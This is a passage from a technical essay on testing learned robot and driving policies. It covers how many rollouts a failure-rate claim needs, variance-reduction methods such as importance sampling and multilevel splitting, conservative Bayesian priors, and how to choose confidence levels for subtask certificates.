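The last row assumes a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The calculation treats every mile as an independent trial with the same risk, which assumes that neither the car nor the roads change. It also treats the human death rate as exactly known, although it is an estimate and had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. Kalra and Paddock say that allowing for this uncertainty would require even more miles. They conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

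The obvious objection is that the assumed fleet is too small. In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400 years that 100 cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", and calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock ask how to decide whether to allow mass use, and that a fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass use. His point seems right, and it applies to robots too. Data from thousands of deployed robots can show that a policy was safe enough, but only after someone has decided to deploy them.

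### Why the error should be relative

The second row of that table uses a relative error, which is a percentage of the failure rate. A fixed margin of one percentage point makes sense for a policy that succeeds about 80% of the time, but for a policy that fails once in a thousand attempts, the same margin includes any rate from zero to eleven failures in a thousand.

With n rollouts and a true failure rate of q, the standard deviation of the observed failure rate is √(q(1 − q)/n). Dividing by q gives the relative error, which is roughly 1/√(nq) when failures are rare. Since nq is the expected number of failures, the relative error depends on how many failures the developer sees. A 95% interval of ±20% relative to q requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures. That takes about 96,000 rollouts if one in a thousand fails, and 96 million if one in a million fails.

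Budde and colleagues mention two sequential algorithms, AdaSelect and EBStop, designed for a relative error target. With these, the developer doesn't have to guess q in advance, but rare failures still take many runs to observe.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in testing. The developer tests the policy mostly under conditions where it is likely to fail, then corrects the estimated failure rate for this choice of conditions.

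Let f(x) be the probability of meeting conditions x in ordinary use, and g(x) the probability of drawing them in the test. Each rollout gets the weight w = f(x)/g(x), so conditions that come up ten times too often count for a tenth as much. The estimate of the failure rate is

q̂ = (1/n) × (sum of w over the failed rollouts)

On average q̂ equals q, because the factor g(x) with which conditions appear in the test cancels against the g(x) in the weight. This requires g to be above zero wherever the policy can fail. With F equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the variance is

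( average of w × F in ordinary use − q² ) / n

In an ordinary test every weight is 1, and the variance formula reduces to q(1 − q)/n. The variance shrinks if most failures happen under conditions with weights far below 1.

In the rolling-ball labyrinth, for example, suppose that 1% of entry states are hard because the ball arrives fast and close to the edge. The policy fails in 10% of these and never in the others, so q = 0.001. An ordinary test of 1,000 rollouts would produce one failure on average, and the standard deviation of the estimate would be about as large as q. If the test instead draws half its entry states from the hard ones, the weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for hard states and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for the rest. About 50 of the 1,000 rollouts then fail, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.001. Its standard deviation is 0.00014, or 14% of q. An ordinary test would need about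 53,000 rollouts to match that.

Suppose the policy also fails once in a thousand attempts from the other entry states, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure rate is then 0.002, but there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 rollouts from those states fails. In that case the estimate is still about 0.001, with a calculated standard deviation of 14% of the estimate. The textbook formula then gives an upper bound of 0.0012, well below the true rate. The standard deviation is misleadingly small because it reflects only the failures that occurred.

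A sound bound on the same data must allow for failures that did not appear in the sample. One such bound takes a Clopper-Pearson upper bound for each group at 97.5% confidence, weights each by how common its group is, and adds them. The hard states, with 50 failures in 500, contribute 0.0013, and the others, with no failures in 500, contribute 0.0073. The total is 0.0086, which is looser than the 0.0047 that an ordinary test would give after one failure in 1,000 rollouts. The general inequalities for bounded scores are also sound here, since no weight exceeds 1.98, but they are looser still, with empirical Bernstein giving about 0.018.

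No choice of sampling distribution g is guaranteed to reduce the number of rollouts needed without some knowledge of where the policy can fail. Suppose we divide all conditions into 1,000 groups that are equally common in use. If the test draws its rollouts independently from g, at least one group has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn each time. A policy that fails always in that group and never elsewhere has a failure rate of 0.001 in use, and the test needs at least 2,995 rollouts to have a 95% chance of exposing it. The large reductions in rollouts from importance sampling therefore depend on evidence from outside the test that failures are rare beyond the sampled region.

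Long rollouts are a further problem if the developer changes the random events during a run as well as its start. If the test raises the chance of a slip in the grid labyrinth from 10% to 20%, each slip multiplies the weight by 0.5 and each normal step multiplies it by 1.125. After 100 steps without a slip, the weight is about 130,000. A single failure in such a run would outweigh all the other results, but most tests would not include one.

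In practice developers don't know the best g, so they search for it. The cross-entropy method, for instance, repeatedly refits g to the failures found so far. This works well when those failures are typical, but it can steer the test away from kinds of failure not yet found. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) notes that such methods have been used to test complete self-driving systems, and that they typically need validated simulation models, fully specified priors or detailed failure data.

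### Multilevel splitting

Some failures happen in stages. Before a ball touches the lava it must come within 20 centimetres of it, then within 10. Multilevel splitting estimates the chance of each stage separately and multiplies:

q = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fail, given the last level)

The developer first runs ordinary rollouts and saves the complete state of the simulator whenever one reaches level 1. The next batch starts from randomly chosen saved states, and the share that reaches level 2 estimates the second factor. The process repeats for each level until the last batch, where some runs end in failure. The method needs a simulator because a real robot can't be restarted from the middle of a near miss. The simulator must be able to save and restore its state, including the policy's memory, and there must be enough randomness after a restart for the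 copies to take different paths.

If there are six stages with a probability of 0.1 each, the failure rate is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage and independent stages, the squared relative errors add up to 6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.054, which gives a relative error of 23%. Reaching the same relative error with ordinary rollouts would take about 18.5 million of them, compared with 6,000 runs here, most of them partial.

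That comparison is idealised, because runs from the same saved state share their history and so carry less information than independent runs. If only a few of the first 1,000 runs get close to the lava, every later stage depends on those few. The estimate is still right on average, but a confidence bound for a stage applies only to the states that happened to be saved.

In the favourable case where every state at a given level has the same chance of reaching the next, the stages are independent binomial experiments. Multiplying the Clopper-Pearson upper bounds for the stages, each computed with a sixth of α, then gives a sound upper bound on the product of their probabilities. With 100 successes in 1,000 trials at every stage, this bound is about four in a million. Establishing the same bound with ordinary rollouts would take about 750,000 without a failure. The assumption is plausible for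 a simple grid, where a level can be a single cell, but hard to defend for a ball whose speed and direction vary.

Splitting also relies on the levels reflecting how failures develop. A camera error that makes lava look like floor could send a ball straight into the lava from a distance. Such a run passes through every level, but these runs are so rare that the 1,000 runs at the first level may not include one, and the saved states would then all come from ordinary near misses. A ball that gets stuck in a corner until time runs out never approaches the lava, so levels based on distance would miss such failures completely.

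### Searching for failures

Failures can be found without sampling, and the review by Mazouni and colleagues describes several methods that search for them in neural policies. Ghosh and co-authors (2018) fit a statistical model that predicts how close each environment setting comes to violating a safety property. They test the setting with the worst predicted outcome, update the model and repeat. Haq and co-authors (2022) and Zolfagharian and co-authors (2023) later used genetic algorithms, which combine and alter the most promising test cases over many rounds and keep those that expose wrong behaviour.

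These searches can find failures that random testing would take years to reach, but the number they find doesn't measure how often the policy fails in use. Twenty failures in 500 searched cases could be twenty versions of an event that occurs once in ten million attempts, or of one that occurs every day. A search that finds no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate unless it has covered every case. One failure disproves the claim that a policy never fails, but it doesn't show that the policy misses a required success probability of 0.99, which allows some failures.

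One formal method in the review, from Corsi and co-authors (2021), does report a percentage. It divides the network's possible inputs into small regions and calculates the share of the input space where the network's decisions violate a property. That share equals the probability of a violation only if all inputs are equally likely, and it applies to single decisions rather than whole rollouts. The method also requires access to the network's weights.

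A search for failures can, however, supply the sampler for importance sampling. In 2018, Uesato and co-authors trained a network to predict which starting conditions would make an agent fail. The agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures of weaker versions from earlier in its training. They ran the conditions with the highest predicted risk to find failures, and used the predictions to choose and weight rollouts when estimating the failure rate. On simulated driving and a simulated humanoid, they reported that finding failures and estimating their rate both took several orders of magnitude less testing than with ordinary random sampling.

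The speed-up depends on the final agent failing in the same kinds of situation as its predecessors. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new one, the predictor will assign a low risk to the conditions that cause it, and the test will rarely sample them. The estimated failure rate is still right on average if every condition has some chance of being selected, but it would be too low in most tests. A developer who needs a guarantee can use the search to find and fix failures first, then certify the final policy with fresh ordinary rollouts.

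### Bringing in earlier evidence

All of these methods use only the rollouts. Developers usually have other knowledge before the final test, such as experience with similar systems or a simple safety monitor that engineers have verified separately. A Bayesian prior can include this knowledge, but a complete prior also contains details that nobody can justify, and those details can determine the result after a test with no failures.

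Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for only two statements of prior belief about the failure rate. The first is a confidence θ that the rate is at or below an engineering goal a. The second is a lower limit on the rate, since even perfect software can't prevent a tyre from bursting. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after testing that the failure rate meets a requirement b, where b is less strict than a.

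They prove that this worst prior has just two possible failure rates. After n flawless rollouts, one of them is a, the highest rate consistent with having met the goal. The other lies just above b, where an inadequate policy is hardest to expose. Bayes' rule then gives a final confidence of

θ(1 − a)ⁿ / ( θ(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ )

The table applies the formula to a required failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and an engineering goal of 1 in 10,000.

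| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Flawless rollouts for 95% final confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The classical test needs 2,995 rollouts, although its 95% confidence level describes the method and not this particular policy. Prior confidence of 80% or 90% that the policy meets its goal reduces the number of rollouts considerably, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* also concludes that high prior confidence could make testing self-driving cars feasible. To certify a failure rate of one in a million, a developer with 90% prior confidence that the policy meets a goal ten times stricter would still need about 830,000 rollouts, which would take 1.6 years at one minute each.

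After a single failure, the worst prior moves its share θ down to the lower limit, because very low failure rates make even one failure improbable. If that limit is one in a million, the developer with 90% prior confidence needs 7,660 rollouts with one failure among them, while the classical bound requires about 4,740. Allowing that the policy might be almost perfect therefore makes the final claim harder to support.

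The method also makes the usual assumptions about the rollouts, including that they are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends it to tests that may not be independent, and finds that confidence in a bound can approach certainty when some tests fail. This is because a record with no failures can't show whether outcomes tend to repeat. Salako and Muhammad find that records of a safety monitor's failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when used cautiously, if they don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. For a subtask, it would be sensible to record whether each failure was a collision, a timeout or something else.

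The main objection to this approach is that θ is hard to justify. In the table, a developer who starts with 95% confidence needs no rollouts, so the claim depends entirely on the evidence for that 95%. Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that anyone could justify such confidence for complex software. If all n systems built with a development method have been adequate, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being adequate, which is only 0.92 after ten successes. They add that software engineering has a long history of strong claims for particular methods with little evidence.

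Strigini, who helped develop the conservative method, accepts in his 2025 reply that confidence after testing depends heavily on confidence before it. He argues that ignoring the earlier evidence is less realistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions to make it safe. The method at least requires the developer to state how much confidence those precautions deserve, so others can challenge the figure. A high θ would be hard to defend for a newly trained neural policy with no comparable predecessors. It would be easier to defend for a simple monitor that stops the robot before it reaches the lava, because engineers can test and verify the monitor by conventional means.

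## What confidence level does a subtask estimate need?

Some decisions about a subtask need no confidence level, and others need one well above 95%, depending on how much harm a wrong estimate would do and how long the mistake would last.

### Choosing what to train next

Neary and colleagues use the same point estimates to choose which subtask to train and to decide when the whole task meets its requirement. Choosing a subtask doesn't require much accuracy. Suppose two subtasks both need a success probability of 0.99 and currently have 0.90 and 0.94, and the program should train the weaker one first. The point estimates put them in the wrong order about 4% of the time with 300 rollouts each, and about 30% of the time with 30 rollouts each. When that happens, the program trains the stronger subtask for 50,000 steps, but that subtask also needed more training. At the speed of the grid labyrinth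 experiments, those steps take about 50 seconds on a laptop.

A lower bound wouldn't improve this choice. If both subtasks have the same number of rollouts, the one with fewer successes has the smaller lower bound at every confidence level, so the order stays the same. A developer would do better to run fewer rollouts during training and save the rest for the final test.

Wrongly giving up on a subtask is more expensive. If the subtask's estimate is too low by chance when its training budget runs out, and no other route is good enough, the program reports that the problem has no solution. The developer then has to pay for more training or divide the task differently. Using an upper confidence bound would make this mistake less common. Since the mistake wastes only time and money, 90% confidence is probably enough.

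### Starting from the whole task

The developer should first choose a confidence level for the whole task and then derive the level for each subtask, because the claim that the task meets its requirement is about the whole task. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend this order for their tests on many sampled tasks. They first fix the overall error allowance, then give each of the n tasks at most about 1/n of it.

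The confidence level a subtask estimate needs depends on how many other bounds the claim relies on. For the five-room detour, an overall level of 95% requires 99% for each room under the union bound, while the joint bound uses the 95% directly. Choosing the overall level is harder than deriving each subtask's level from it.

### When a certified policy fails its next run

Suppose the developer certifies a policy only if L is at least p0, and the policy then runs once more, independently of the test. There is a simple limit on the chance that the developer certifies the policy and it then fails this run:

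P(certified and then fails) ≤ the larger of 1 − p0 and α

The proof has two cases. If the policy is adequate (p is at least p0), it fails its next run with probability at most 1 − p0, whether or not the developer certifies it. If it is inadequate (p is below p0), the developer certifies it only when L is above p, which happens with probability at most α. The larger of 1 − p0 and α is therefore an upper bound for every policy, and for any mixture of adequate and inadequate policies.

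For a claim of 0.999 success probability at 95% confidence, the limit is 0.05. The confidence level sets this limit, so raising the required probability to 0.9999 would not change it. A claim of 0.95 at 99.9% confidence has the same limit, but because of the required probability. The labyrinth's requirement of 0.95 at 95% confidence is balanced, since both parts give a limit of 0.05.

The same number of rollouts can often support a better-balanced claim. A test of 2,995 rollouts without a failure supports a success probability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence, but it also supports one of at least 0.9979 at 99.79% confidence. A developer who plans the test around the second claim gets a limit of 0.0021 instead of 0.05.

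However, this limit assumes only that the method is sound, and even an absurd method can be sound. For example, a method could ignore the rollouts and set L = 1 in a random 5% of cases and L = 0 in the rest. It would certify a hopeless policy 5% of the time, and the policy would then fail immediately.

The probability that a policy passes a test of 2,995 flawless rollouts and then fails on its next run is at most 1/2,996, or about 0.033%, whatever its true success probability p. This is because, if exactly one of the 2,996 runs fails, the failure is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it comes last is 1/2,996. Anyone who knows how the developer did the test can rely on this bound, while someone who knows only the claim "0.999 at 95% confidence" has to assume 5%. For a single use, the number of flawless rollouts therefore matters far more than the confidence level.

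### How many certified policies are inadequate?

The result above bounds the chance that a policy is certified and then fails, but not the share of certified policies that are inadequate, which is what someone choosing from a library of certified policies would want to know.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate policies. Half are just below the requirement and pass the test 5% of the time. The other half meet the requirement but pass only 10% of the time. On average, the developer certifies 25 inadequate policies and 50 adequate ones, so about a third of the certified policies are inadequate, even though the test is sound at 95% confidence.

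These pass rates are realistic. A test for p0 = 0.99 that requires 299 rollouts without a failure passes policies just below 0.99 about 5% of the time, and policies with p = 0.9923 about 10% of the time. In general, if b is the share of inadequate candidates, a their pass rate and g the pass rate of adequate ones, the share of inadequate policies among those certified is

ab / (ab + g(1 − b))

If nine in ten candidates are just below the requirement, for example, 82% of the certified policies are inadequate.

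A higher confidence level requires a longer test without failures, which also rejects more of the good policies. The table shows the share of certified policies that are inadequate when half the candidates have a success probability just below 0.99.

| Success probability of the good half | 299 flawless rollouts (95% confidence) | 459 flawless rollouts (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9923 | 33% | 26% |
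| 0.995 | 18% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 6% | 1.5% |

If the good candidates are only slightly better than required, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% hardly helps. Training them to a success probability of 0.999 helps much more, and a larger test that allows a few failures also helps.

The inadequate policies in this example are only just below 0.99, and the 75 certified policies have an average success probability of about 0.9915, which is above the requirement. If the inadequate half of the candidates had p = 0.98 instead, each would pass the 299-rollout test with a probability of only 0.24%, and about 2% of the certified policies would be inadequate. A user who cares about the average number of failures could therefore accept a library in which a third of the policies are slightly below the requirement. The composition theorem, however, requires every subtask to reach its own p0.

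Developers rarely know b, but they can use their own test records to roughly limit the share of passing policies that are inadequate. With 1,000 candidates and α = 5%, at most 50 inadequate policies pass on average. If 75 policies pass, up to about two-thirds of them could be inadequate, compared with about 8% if 600 pass. This only works if developers record failed tests too.

### One use or many

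Schnitzer and colleagues distinguish between guarantees for a single future episode and guarantees for sustained performance. They consider the first kind appropriate when even one failure is unacceptable, as in medical decisions. Their example of the second kind is a robot that can slip occasionally in a new warehouse as long as its average throughput stays high enough.

The confidence level matters more for sustained use, because a wrong certificate applies to every later run. For example, a policy with p = 0.9867 has a 1.8% chance of passing the 299-rollout test for a requirement of 0.99. Over a million later runs, it would fail about 13,300 times, 3,300 more than the requirement allows. A developer who certifies the policy gets all 3,300 extra failures and one who rejects it gets none, so the average over all repetitions of the test, about 60 extra failures per million runs, doesn't describe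 what any developer would see.

If a developer trained and certified a new policy for every run, each of these errors would affect only one run. But when a developer certifies one policy and uses it a million times, an error in that certification affects all of those runs. In that case α is the chance of a lasting problem, so it makes little sense to compare it with the failure rate of a single run.

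When a subtask policy is reused in new tasks, an error in its estimate affects those tasks too. Neary and colleagues trained three subtask policies for their first rolling-ball labyrinth, reused two existing policies in the second, and needed no new training for the fourth. Their optimiser tends to select routes that need little further training, so a policy whose estimate is too high is especially likely to be reused.

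Suppose a developer keeps a library of 100 certified subtasks. If each certificate has 95% confidence, up to five may be wrong on average, and a new task that uses five of the subtasks has up to a 25% chance of including a wrong one. To have 95% confidence that all 100 certificates are correct, the developer can give each an error allowance of 0.05%. Showing p ≥ 0.99 then takes 757 rollouts without a failure instead of 299, but the 95% confidence covers every task built from the library, provided the entry states still match.

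A rough calculation shows how α should depend on the amount of use. Let c be the cost of one rollout, D the cost of a wrong certificate and b the chance that the candidate is just below the requirement. A test without failures takes about ln(1/α)/(1 − p0) rollouts, so the expected cost of testing and wrong certificates is

c × ln(1/α)/(1 − p0) + b × α × D

This is lowest when

α = c / ((1 − p0) × b × D)

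With p0 = 0.99, b = 0.5 and a wrong certificate that is as bad as having to run 10,000 rollouts, the best α is 2%. If the developer plans to use the policy a hundred times as often, D is a hundred times as large and α falls to 0.02%, which adds only about 460 rollouts. The formula ignores the harm of rejecting good policies, so it is only a starting point.

One reason not to make α extremely small is that a wrong certificate can be discovered later by continuing to count failures. After 10,000 runs, the policy with p = 0.9867 would have failed about 133 times, while a policy at exactly 0.99 would fail at least that many times in only about one in a thousand cases. Counting failures is adequate when a failure means a dropped parcel, but not when the robot's first serious failure injures somebody.

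The value of α accounts only for chance errors in the rollouts. If the program that scores the rollouts has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, reducing α from 0.1% to 0.001% hardly changes the total risk, so the developer's time is better spent checking the scoring program.

### The usual levels and their reasons

Most published confidence levels are conventions. Budde and colleagues have the user set the level before sampling starts, and mention 0.95 as a typical value in statistical model checking. Robot researchers often report 95% intervals too, although some use 90%. The 95% convention goes back to Ronald Fisher, who in the 1920s called one in twenty a convenient limit for judging the results of experiments, without considering a policy that would run a million times after a single test.

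The table shows how many flawless rollouts some common levels require for the same claim, p ≥ 0.99.

| Confidence level | Example of its use | Flawless rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | some component data under IEC 61508 | 120 |
| 90% | other component data under IEC 61508 | 230 |
| 95% | statistical model checking | 299 |
| 98.9% | each noise setting tested by GS and colleagues | 448 |
| 99.99% | each task tested by Schnitzer and colleagues | 917 |

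IEC 61508 is an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. According to Analog Devices' *How to Change the Confidence Level of Your Reliability Predictions*, some of its clauses require data at 70% confidence and others at 90%, depending on what the data are for. The chip maker gets such data by running chips for 1,000 or 2,000 hours at 125°C and using a formula to convert the results to normal temperatures. An error in that conversion would affect the estimated failure rate at any confidence level.

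These lower levels apply to component failure data rather than to the acceptance of a learned policy, so they do not justify using 70% for a subtask. Tests that more closely resemble policy acceptance use higher levels, such as the 95% usually used in fatigue tests of heart valves.

The highest confidence level in the table, 99.99%, comes from dividing an error allowance among many tasks. Schnitzer and colleagues have an overall allowance of 0.01 for 200 tasks. An equal split would give each task 0.00005, but they use 0.0001 because their theorem still holds if a few bounds are wrong. The higher confidence level makes the bounds moderately less precise. For a task with 1,000 rollouts and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% at 95% confidence and 0.9% at 99.99%.

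GS and colleagues divide an overall error allowance of 10% among a grid of nine combinations of sensor and action noise, which gives 98.9% confidence for each. At that level, the policy for the simulated car without disturbances did not pass, because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%, just over the permitted 5%. At 95% confidence the bound would have been 4.96%, and the policy would have passed.

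GS and colleagues explain that the confidence level controls statistical uncertainty, while the permitted failure rate expresses how much risk the user will tolerate. These are separate quantities, but choosing a confidence level is also a choice about risk. Setting α = 10% means accepting up to a one in ten chance of approving a policy that doesn't meet the requirement. They give no reason for choosing 90%, and a telecoms operator that plans to run the same policy across a national network might well want a higher level.

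### Reporting a curve instead of one level

Since different users need different confidence levels, a developer could report L for every level. This takes no extra rollouts. For the two examples with 300 rollouts, part of the curve of L against confidence level looks like this.

| Confidence level | L for 300 of 300 | L for 285 of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.996 | 0.941 |
| 90% | 0.992 | 0.930 |
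| 95% | 0.990 | 0.924 |
| 99% | 0.985 | 0.913 |
| 99.9% | 0.977 | 0.899 |

The main advantage of the curve is that other people can use it for purposes the developer didn't foresee. Someone who builds a task from five such subtasks can read each curve at 99%, and someone with 50 subtasks can read it at 99.9%. A single bound at 95% would be of little use to either. The curve also shows how sensitive a verdict is to the confidence level, which would have been informative for the simulated car.

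The main danger is that people will choose the confidence level after seeing the curve. Suppose the requirement is p ≥ 0.99 and the developer always reports the highest confidence level at which the lower bound L reaches 0.99. For 300 successes in 300 trials, that level is 95.1%. For 285 successes, the same rule still produces a claim that p ≥ 0.99, but at a confidence level close to zero. If the policy's true success probability is just below 0.99, every such claim is false, whatever its confidence level.

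The method guarantees that an inadequate policy reaches a reported level of 95% or more at most 5% of the time. This protects a user who decided beforehand to accept only policies that reach 95%, but not one who sees 91% and then decides that 90% is enough. For this reason, Schnitzer and colleagues fix each task's error allowance independently of the rollouts.

A curve also makes it easier to mistake confidence for probability. The Clopper-Pearson values for all levels trace out a beta distribution, so a plot of them looks just like a Bayesian posterior. Many readers would wrongly conclude from the first row of the table that the policy's p has a 70% chance of being above 0.996. A single number at 95% can be misread in the same way, but perhaps less easily.

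For a test with a fixed number of rollouts, the developer can report the numbers of successes and rollouts, how the test was run, and the verdict at a confidence level chosen in advance. Anyone can then calculate L for any other level. For a sequential test, the developer also has to report the stopping rule.
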